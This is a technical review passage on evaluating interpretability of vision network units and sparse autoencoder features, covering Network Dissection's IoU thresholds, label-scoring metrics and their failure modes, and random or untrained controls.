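Network Dissection treats each channel as if its job were to outline a concept, and measures how well it does that. For this purpose Bau and colleagues merged five labelled datasets into Broden, the collection that Fong and Vedaldi later used for Net2Vec. Most of Broden's labels mark individual pixels, but those for textures and scenes cover a whole image. For each channel $k$, the procedure is:

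1. Record the activation map on every image, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the values exceed, counting all locations in all images.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image by interpolating between the cells.
3. Mark the region $M_k(x)$ where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ for every concept $c$.

The comparison is a single IoU for the whole dataset:

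$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The IoU is the sum of the intersections over all images divided by the sum of the unions, so a photograph with a large dog counts for more than one with a small dog. For a texture concept, the sums leave out images that have no texture labels, and the same rule applies to other kinds of label. Bau and colleagues give each channel the label with the highest IoU, and call the channel a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

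Suppose channel 87, the invented "dog unit", marks 500,000 pixels, dogs cover 1,000,000, and 250,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 250,000 / 1,250,000, or 0.2, even though half of the marked pixels are on dogs. Few real units score higher. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) singles out bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25 as especially good.

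Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, report these counts for the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Trained on | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (256 units) | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet (256 units) | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 (2,048 units) | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 (2,048 units) | Places | 774 | 84 |

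The networks trained on ImageNet had more detectors for dogs than for any other object, so a unit like channel 87 would be unsurprising in them. The networks trained on Places learned to classify scenes without object labels, yet they detected a wider range of objects.

Larger layers have an advantage in such counts because each extra unit is another chance of a match. Of the architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared, ResNet had the most distinct detectors, but VGG-16 had the most per unit. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found many more distinct detectors, although accuracy was slightly lower. With so many units and concepts, some matches will be accidental.

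### What an IoU of 4% means

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that 0.04 is a surprisingly low bar and that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. How low it is depends on the size of the concept. If a unit is active at 0.5% of locations, a concept covers a share $s$ of them, and both hold at a share $o$, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{o}{0.005+s-o}$$

Solving for the overlap that gives exactly 0.04 shows how much of the unit's active region has to lie on the concept:

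| Share of locations the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active region needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| More than 12.5% | Below 0.04 | Impossible |

A unit can count as a detector for a small object even when 92% of its active region lies outside that object. The remaining 8% is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, so the match is meaningful, but "detector" overstates it. For a concept that covers a large area, such as sky, the same threshold can be very strict or impossible to reach.

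Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a fair defence of using 0.04 to compare networks, but it doesn't help in judging whether a particular unit deserves its label. The critique's claim that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass goes too far, however, since 858 of 2,048 (42%) do.

A unit with a low IoU can also perform well on whole images. In the 2020 version of the method, which marks the top 1% of locations and takes its labels from a segmentation model, Bau and colleagues found a unit in VGG-16 with an IoU of only 9.0% for airplanes. Thresholding its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on airplane images and the accuracy on all other images. But airplanes are rare in ImageNet, so if the unit is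 equally accurate on both groups, only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold shows an airplane.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted. For the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable. The workers also saw only images that activated the unit strongly, so this check, like a contact sheet, doesn't show how the unit responds to other images.

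### Rotated axes and untrained networks

Bau and colleagues tested the view, then usual, that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units in the same layer. They multiplied the activations $a$ of AlexNet's 256 channels by a random rotation matrix $Q$ and ran the whole procedure on the new axes, $r=Qa$.

A rotation loses no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then $g(Q^\top r)=g(a)$, so a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same answers. The rotation only changes how the information is divided among the axes. Suppose channel A has an activation of 10 on dogs and 0 on grass, and channel B has the reverse. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces A with $(A+B)/\sqrt2$, which is 7.1 on both dogs and grass. Only the other new axis still separates them. With 256 channels, every new axis mixes all of the old ones.

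Fully rotating the activations reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number dropped for both. They also retrained the top layers of a network on rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation, so the top layers can use the rotated activations almost as well as the original ones.

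This is a strong control for a claim about units, because the rotated axes come from the same trained layer and carry the same information. It rules out the possibility that any direction would have matched a concept equally well. The result is consistent with Fong and Vedaldi's finding that combinations of channels outperform single ones, since they fitted each combination to a concept instead of choosing it at random.

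The 80% figure needs some care because it counts axes above a fixed cut-off, so a moderate fall in IoU could remove many detectors at once. The original axes may also have an advantage that has little to do with concepts, because a ReLU channel is zero at many locations, while a random mixture of 256 channels is rarely zero.

Some rotated axes still looked convincing. For the concept "head", the best rotated axis had highly consistent top images but a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

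Training can apparently scramble the axes too. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network easily rotate its axes as it learns.

A rotated layer is still trained, so it cannot show how many matches would exist without training. To test this, Bau and colleagues dissected an AlexNet with random weights, which had the fewest distinct detectors of the networks they compared. In a network they followed through training, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training set.

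The kind of training also affects which detectors appear. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since it never receives colour as input. These results are good evidence that object detectors come from learning and not from the network's architecture. But AlexNet was the only architecture with an untrained version, so ResNet's much higher counts can't be compared with those of an untrained network of the same width.

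### One unit, several verdicts

Researchers who score whole images instead of pixels have many measures to choose from, and the choice can turn an excellent detector into a poor one. Gale and colleagues compared several measures on more than 5,000 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Four of them show the disagreement best:

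- **Precision** is the share of the unit's 60 strongest images that belong to one class.
- **CCMAS**, or class-conditional mean activation selectivity, compares the unit's mean activation on a class, $\mu_A$, with its mean on all other images: $(\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A})$.
- **Recall at perfect precision** is the share of a class that activates the unit more than any image from another class does.
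- **Maximum informedness** is the share of a class above a threshold, plus the share of other images below it, minus 1, at whichever class and threshold give the highest value.

Neuron 255 in the second fully connected layer had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.9 for monarch butterflies. Its recall at perfect precision was 0.08, and no unit in the network had a higher recall on this measure. A recall of 0.08 means that some image of another class activated the neuron more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

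CCMAS is the easiest of the four measures to score highly on. In the same layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the monarch images and zero on the rest, and averages 0.05 on other images. Its mean for monarchs is 1, so its CCMAS is 0.95 / 1.05, or 0.90, even though it is inactive on 90% of monarch images. Units that are inactive on most images easily get high scores because their mean activation on images outside the class, $\mu_{\neg A}$, is so small.

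Informedness accounts for misses but can be high despite many false alarms. A threshold that includes 96% of the 1,241 monarchs and 5% of the other 720,295 images has an informedness of 0.91, equal to the highest value Gale and colleagues found. It selects about 1,190 monarchs and 36,000 other images. For every unit they examined, at least 96% of the images above its best threshold belonged to other classes.

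Gale and colleagues also took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and tested them on ImageNet's school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the units reached a precision of 0.75, and at least one scored zero. They conclude that Network Dissection mislabelled such units as object detectors. The comparison is not quite fair, because it changes both the images and the task. A unit may outline buses reasonably well in street scenes and still respond more strongly to something else in ImageNet, which would be a good reason to name the probing dataset along with the label.

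### Two lists of numbers and a unit for pets

These measures disagree because each one misses a different kind of mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this by writing 18 metrics, drawn partly from 19 earlier studies, in one form. Every metric compares two lists of numbers, the unit's activation on each input and a label for whether the proposed concept is present in that input. An evaluation depends on four choices: the metric, the source of the concept labels, whether an "input" is an image, a pixel or a word, and the probing dataset.

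For metrics that count a unit as simply on or off, let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate it and $C$ the set that contain the concept. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues measure how well the label predicts the unit's activity, so they use "recall" for the share of active inputs that the label covers. Gale and colleagues call the same quantity "precision" because they measure how well the unit predicts the class.

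Take again the unit that responds to pets, with its probing dataset of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active on the first three. Four possible labels score as follows:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Pet" ties with "animal" on recall, because both labels cover every active image, and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, because the unit is active on every image these three labels cover. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, since $F_1=2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

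Real labels can also be too narrow or too broad. "Dog" would be too narrow a label for channel 87 if the channel responded to fire engines as well as dogs, and too broad if it responded only to dogs facing the camera. Precision would not reveal the first error, and recall would not reveal the second.

The same label can be too broad or too narrow for a unit, depending on the activation threshold. For neuron 1199, the butterfly unit, "monarch" is too broad if only the top 60 images count as active, because most monarch images are not among them. It is too narrow at the much lower threshold that maximises informedness. The IoU is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, while the measures that Gale and colleagues criticise give 0.98 and 0.92.

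### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests of a metric, modelled on the 2018 randomization tests for saliency maps. Both start from a unit and its correct or best-fitting label:

- **Missing labels:** remove each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** add positive labels to randomly chosen other inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad.

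A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which the score fell by more than 0.001. They used real units from eight settings, including image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, and simulated units whose activity matches a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to detect the damage in more than 90% of cases on every version of the tests. These are the results for 11 of the 18 metrics, in percent:

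| Metric | Missing, real units | Missing, simulated | Extra, real units | Extra, simulated | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | No |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | No |
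| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Yes |

(AUC is the chance that an active input has a higher concept value than an inactive one, with ties counting as half. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept varies.)

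Recall's 0% follows from its formula. Adding labels doesn't change the number of active inputs and can only increase how many of them the label covers, so the score never falls. Precision has a similar problem when labels are removed. Random removal shrinks the numerator and denominator by about the same proportion, so for real units the score rises or falls by chance.

Only the five metrics at the bottom of the table passed. Two were borderline and eleven failed. The failures include recall, which researchers measure when they ask people whether a label fits the images that activate a unit most strongly. Recall is popular because nobody has to label the inactive images. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study of units that used a passing metric. Even Network Dissection, which scores units by IoU, used something close to recall when crowd workers checked its labels.

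Informedness and CCMAS were not among the 18 metrics, but each is closely related to one that was. Informedness is twice the "inverse balanced accuracy" minus 1, and CCMAS is a rescaled mean activation difference. Inverse balanced accuracy and mean activation difference both failed on missing labels, so informedness and CCMAS could also be high when a label is too narrow. Similarly, the airplane unit's 85.6% balanced accuracy doesn't establish whether the unit responds to airplanes or to a wider category that includes them.

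IoU passed the test, but for the final-layer units of a network trained on Places365, it detected missing labels only 57% of the time. A likely reason is that the threshold makes a unit active on far fewer inputs than contain the concept. If a unit is active on 10 images, all of dogs, in a dataset with 1,000 dog images, its IoU is 10 / 1,000, or 0.0100. If half the labels are removed, on average 5 of the 10 active images keep theirs, so the IoU is 5 / 505, or 0.0099. Under such a strict threshold, IoU behaves almost like precision. Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% threshold can have this effect for concepts that cover much more of the images than that.

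The extra-labels test adds labels at random, whereas a real label that is too broad covers related things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ImageNet classes, using broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Recall again scored 0%, and IoU and correlation both scored above 99%. Some of the failing metrics did better than before, but none passed.

### Why rare concepts break a metric

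Most concepts are absent from most images, and on many metrics, being right about those images raises a label's score. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a flamingo, and a unit is active on exactly those 10. If the flamingo label is also wrongly applied to 10 other images, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the label is still right about the remaining 9,990. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. If 4,000 images had shown flamingos and the label had been wrongly applied to another 4,000, accuracy would have fallen to 0.6.

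The simulated units show the same pattern. The figures are the fall in each score after the extra labels are added:

| Share of inputs with the concept | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.148 | 0.500 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.147 | 0.500 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.146 | 0.497 |

The mean activation difference barely changes when labels are missing, so it fails to detect them. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on 10 flamingo images and 0 on the other 9,990 images. If 5 of the flamingo labels are removed, the average activation of the labelled images stays at 1, and the average of the unlabelled images rises from 0 to only 0.0005. The difference falls from 1 to 0.9995.

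A metric's performance on rare concepts matters for hidden units because nobody knows in advance how often a unit will be active. A single ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, and sparse autoencoders are trained so that each feature is rarely active. A metric that works on common concepts may therefore be useless for the units people most want to name.

### Mixing top images with random ones

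Labelling every image is expensive, so some researchers compute the correlation on a small sample, half of it from the images that activate the unit most and half chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, drew 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. Correlation passes both tests on a full dataset but fails the extra-labels test on this kind of sample.

The failure occurs because the random half of the sample rarely includes an image with one of the extra labels. If these labels fall on about 0.1% of the images, the chance that at least one of 25 random images has one is about 2.5%. In all other samples, the broad label looks identical to the correct one. The simulation result is close to this estimate, with the score falling in only 2.7% of cases. When the concept covers 10% of the images, the chance is $1-0.9^{25}$, or 93%, and the problem largely disappears.

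Sampling of this kind is therefore close to measuring recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why earlier labels for neurons in language models had very high correlations but fairly low F1 scores.

Oversampling the strongest images is acceptable if each image's weight reflects how likely it was to enter the sample. This weighting removes the bias but can't make up for a small random sample. Each of the 25 random images would stand for about 4% of the dataset, so the score would change a great deal if just one of them were labelled with the concept. A researcher studying a rare concept still needs a large random sample or an easy way to label every image.

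### Units whose concept is known

Each neuron in a classifier's final layer has a known correct label, because training assigned it a class. Oikarinen and colleagues used these neurons, and other units trained to represent given concepts, for a second test of the metrics. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect metric would score 1 on this test, and random guessing would score about 0.

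Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top and random images 0.66. This ranking broadly supports the first tests, but some gaps are small. Precision failed the missing-labels test and still scored 0.80, just below IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU scores lower because it reduces activations to on or off, and no single threshold suits every unit.

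The choice of wrong labels matters a great deal. With one image classifier, they first used only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and then added units and labels for 400 broader categories:

| Metric | 1,000 classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Any of these metrics can pick out "poodle" as the label for a poodle neuron when the alternatives are unrelated, like "teapot". But if the alternatives include "dog" and "animal", those labels also get perfect recall. An evaluation of channel 87 that compares "dog" only with unrelated labels would therefore be too easy.

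Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to a unit's activations, a defect that neither test reveals. Adding 1 to all of the pet unit's activations makes them 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The cosine similarity for "pet" then drops from 1 to 0.89, while the one for "animal" rises from 0.71 to 0.95, so the wrong label now scores higher. Nothing important about the unit has changed, since the next layer could cancel the added constant by adjusting its offsets. On a network trained to recognise features of birds, the same shift reduced cosine similarity's score on known units from around 0.9 to below 0.05. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead, which is unaffected because it subtracts the mean first.

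They also caution that passing the two label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric, and that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. The tests evaluate the metric, not the unit, so a score from a good metric still needs a control such as an untrained network.

### Labels from image-generation prompts

Some evaluations avoid labelling. They use images generated from a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" as positive examples and ordinary photographs from a dataset as negatives. Some of those photographs also show dogs, so the labels are incomplete, much as in the missing-labels test.

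Suppose an evaluator adds 50 generated dog pictures to a probing dataset of 50,000 photographs, 5,000 of which show dogs. A perfect dog unit is active on 5,050 images, but only 50 have the label. If the label is treated as a prediction of the unit's activity, recall and IoU are both about 1%, while precision is 100%. Evaluators who use prompts as labels therefore tend to choose metrics that missing labels barely affect, such as the mean activation difference. This is a sensible response to bad labels, but the evaluation then can't detect labels that are too narrow. If channel 87 responded to every furry animal, it would be active on all 50 generated dogs and get perfect precision for "dog".

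Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to have a separate model label every image, generated or not, so that dogs in the ordinary photographs count as dogs. The other is to measure precision on the generated pictures and recall on the photographs that activate the unit, then combine the two into an F1 score. Cats and bears in the photographs that activate channel 87 would then lower its recall for "dog", and therefore its F1 score.

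## Vision sparse autoencoders compared with untrained ones

Many researchers now name the features of sparse autoencoders instead of a network's own neurons. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations for an image, $v$, and tries to rebuild them from a few active features:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^\top z+b$$

The encoder turns $v$ into a list of feature values $z$, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. The decoder adds up one direction for each active feature. Training reduces the difference between $v$ and the reconstruction $\hat v$.

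Researchers train sparse autoencoders on vision networks because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. An autoencoder feature that matched one such direction would be easier to name than a neuron. Researchers treat each feature as a unit because it gives one number per image or image patch. But training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a feature matches any concept people have a word for.

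### Features whose strongest images look alike

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for these features using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Its MonoSemanticity score (MS) averages the similarity between pairs of images, as judged by a second network, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

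In each of five CLIP layers, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored better than the neurons, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more candidates.

In 1,000 questions, 71 participants compared the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched MS 79% of the time overall, 56% when the two units' scores were close, and 94% when they were far apart. However, these sets don't show how the units respond to other images.

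Pach and colleagues also showed that features can affect a network's output. They attached an autoencoder to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, and steered the model by forcing a "pencil" feature to high values. The love poem they had requested turned into a text about pencils. They compared steering only with no steering, so it is unclear how much steering along an arbitrary direction would have changed the output.

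### Matching features to birds and everyday objects

Neither the image comparisons nor the steering included an untrained autoencoder. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) added this control. The study covered CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, using two datasets. CUB has bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO has everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. The autoencoders had 128 to 4,096 features and received one activation vector per image, so the features had no activation maps.

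The matching score treats a feature as on whenever its value is above zero. For each attribute, a search picks up to three features and counts the group as on if any member is on. It starts with the feature that best matches the attribute, then looks for one that matches the images still missing. The score is the average F1 over all $A$ attributes:

$$\text{MATCHScore}=\frac1A\sum_{a}F_1\Big(y_a,\;\bigvee_{l\in S_a}z_l\Big)$$

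Here $y_a$ lists which images have attribute $a$, $S_a$ is the chosen group, $z_l$ is the on-off response of feature $l$, and $\bigvee$ means "at least one is on".

Groups of features help when an autoencoder has split a concept across several of them. Suppose ten images show striped breasts. One feature is on for six of them and nothing else, and another is on for the other four and one unrelated image. Their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.53, but together they reach 0.95. In the experiments, groups consistently did better than single features. A high score for a group therefore doesn't justify naming any one of its features after the attribute.

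A feature can match an attribute just because the two tend to occur together. The four images that most strongly activated one feature matched to the COCO label "sports ball" all showed tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images, in which one attribute replaces another, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one kind of object disappears.

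For each pair, let $\delta$ be 1 if the matched group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. With $\Delta$ as the average over all pairs,

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ uses the group for the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the group for the removed one. Suppose the groups for added attributes switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, while the groups for removed attributes switch off in 40% and on in 10%. The score is then 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. For scenes, only the second term applies. A tennis feature that stayed on after the ball disappeared would add nothing.

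### What happened without training

Klotz and colleagues repeated the scoring on CLIP with two controls, an autoencoder with random weights and features with random activations. They also tested three existing metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Untrained autoencoder | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Agreement with labelled attributes | Clear drop | Clear drop |
| TAPAScore | Response to changing one attribute | Drop to nearly zero | Drop to nearly zero |
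| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | How well a classifier can predict attributes from features | Little change on CUB, drop on COCO | Little change on CUB, drop on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images close together in CLIP stay close in feature space | Strong rise | Drop |

CKNNA may have risen because random combinations of activations tend to preserve the distances between images, so an untrained autoencoder can keep neighbours together without separating any concepts. CKNNA is therefore a reasonable check on whether information survives, but poor evidence that features are interpretable. MS scores single features, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole autoencoders, so its failure here doesn't contradict the finding that people's judgements agree with MS when they compare two features.

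TAPAScore also has the advantage that features that switch on and off at random cancel out and score about zero, while F1 has no fixed score for such features. The matching scores of untrained autoencoders rose steadily with the number of features on both datasets and both networks. If each untrained feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching an attribute fairly well, the chance that at least one does is 12% with 128 features and 98% with 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

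The untrained condition paired a random autoencoder with a trained CLIP network. The control therefore measures what training the autoencoder adds, much as Bau and colleagues' rotated axes tested whether a network's own axes were special. It can't measure how much of a score depends on what CLIP learned. That would require training an autoencoder on a CLIP network with random weights.

### More features, weaker responses

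A higher matching score did not always come with a better response to edited images, which TAPAScore measures. For TopK, a common autoencoder design, on CLIP and CUB, the adjusted matching score kept rising as the number of features grew to 2,048, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across autoencoders when features were matched in groups, and negatively correlated when they were matched individually.

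Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but this advice may not hold generally. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and one design had its best TAPAScores on birds at the largest sizes. Some of the decline could also be due to overfitting, because the team trained the bird autoencoders only on CUB, a fairly small dataset, and two designs reconstructed new images less well as features were added.

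Klotz and colleagues also checked whether edits affected groups of features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same. These groups switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. They call these rates low, but 21% is high if the aim is to name a feature after a single attribute. Some of the switches may come from imperfect edits. Reviewers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter and rejected about 11%.

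### Explanations from captioned patches

Labelled attributes limit which concepts a researcher can find. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) avoid fixed labels by adapting the autointerpretability score (AIS) from language models. They divide each image into 16 patches and use a model to caption each one. A language model, Gemma, receives the captions and feature values for five strongly activating images and generates an explanation of what the feature responds to. Gemma then uses this explanation to predict the feature's values on the patches of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The AIS is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

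In a control with shuffled captions, the average AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. However, sampling strongly activating and random images in this way makes overly broad explanations hard to detect, as it does for labels.

The user study gives AIS some support. Sixteen participants explained two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their values on new images. Over 14 images, their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma's predictions were more accurate than the participants' average for both features. But both features are easy to name, so the study can't show whether AIS works on obscure ones.

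Chiaburu and colleagues then compared AIS with six standard measures. They used 27 combinations of three datasets (CUB, Caltech101 and 100 classes of ImageNet), three networks (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer) and three autoencoder designs. The average AIS ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. No standard measure had a correlation with AIS stronger than 0.6 in either direction. For MS, the reported scores give a correlation of about −0.33. The only strong correlations between standard measures were among the share of active features and two properties of the decoder's directions, and two of those three correlations ran in the opposite direction from what theory predicts.

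The disagreement between MS and AIS may be partly an artefact of how MS is normalised. Chiaburu and colleagues divide the weighted similarities by the number of image pairs, following the formula that Pach and colleagues printed. If a perfect parrot feature has a value of 1 on 10 near-identical images and 0 on 990 others, only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs have nonzero weight, so its MS is about 0.00009. Dividing by the total weight instead would give about 1. Pach and colleagues report scores near 1.00 for sparse features, which are possible only if they divided by the total weight.

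The printed formula penalises features for being rarely active. For every combination of dataset and network, the average MS fell as the designs became sparser, from half of features active to a fifth to under 1%. The sparsest design nevertheless had the highest AIS in six of the nine combinations. Its average AIS was 0.35, against 0.26 and 0.08 for the other two, which were hardly sparse by the standards of the field. The low scores in this study are therefore weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they appear.

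In DINOv2's final layer on CUB, the features also scored better on AIS than the original neurons (0.35 versus 0.28). That comparison has no untrained autoencoder, so it can't show how much of the difference came from training.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders with random parts can score nearly as well as fully trained ones. They studied two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In a second, "soft-frozen" version, they let them turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values but trained its thresholds and the decoder.

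The main results are close, at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Interpretability is how often a language model, given a description of a feature, correctly predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing tests how well the best single feature identifies a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

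However, no single random version achieved all three results. These are the scores for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one autoencoder design:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The encoder determines what a feature responds to, and both frozen-decoder versions trained it normally. Their features could have learned to detect real patterns, so it is not surprising that they can be described well. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for claims about selectivity, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its sparse probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, which shows how much choosing the best of 73,728 features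 can raise the score.

In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Agreement between training runs also needs a control. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computing power, reconstruction can seem to have converged while runs remain about as similar to each other as random sets of directions are, with a difference of no more than 1.5%.

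The numerical results don't carry over directly to vision. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP only by looking at images that activated rare features. Some trained features in two layers were clearer than the random ones, while many in two other layers were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues provide better evidence for vision, and found a clear gap between trained and untrained autoencoders. But their control was entirely untrained, so partly random autoencoders might still score close to trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

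### People predicting where a feature responds

The best evidence that people can understand these features comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). The paper first examines an older test in which participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new images activates it. When the most activating images were replaced with ones from the middle of the ranking, participants should have had to guess. They still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the least activating examples. The ResNet scored higher on the original test, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline.

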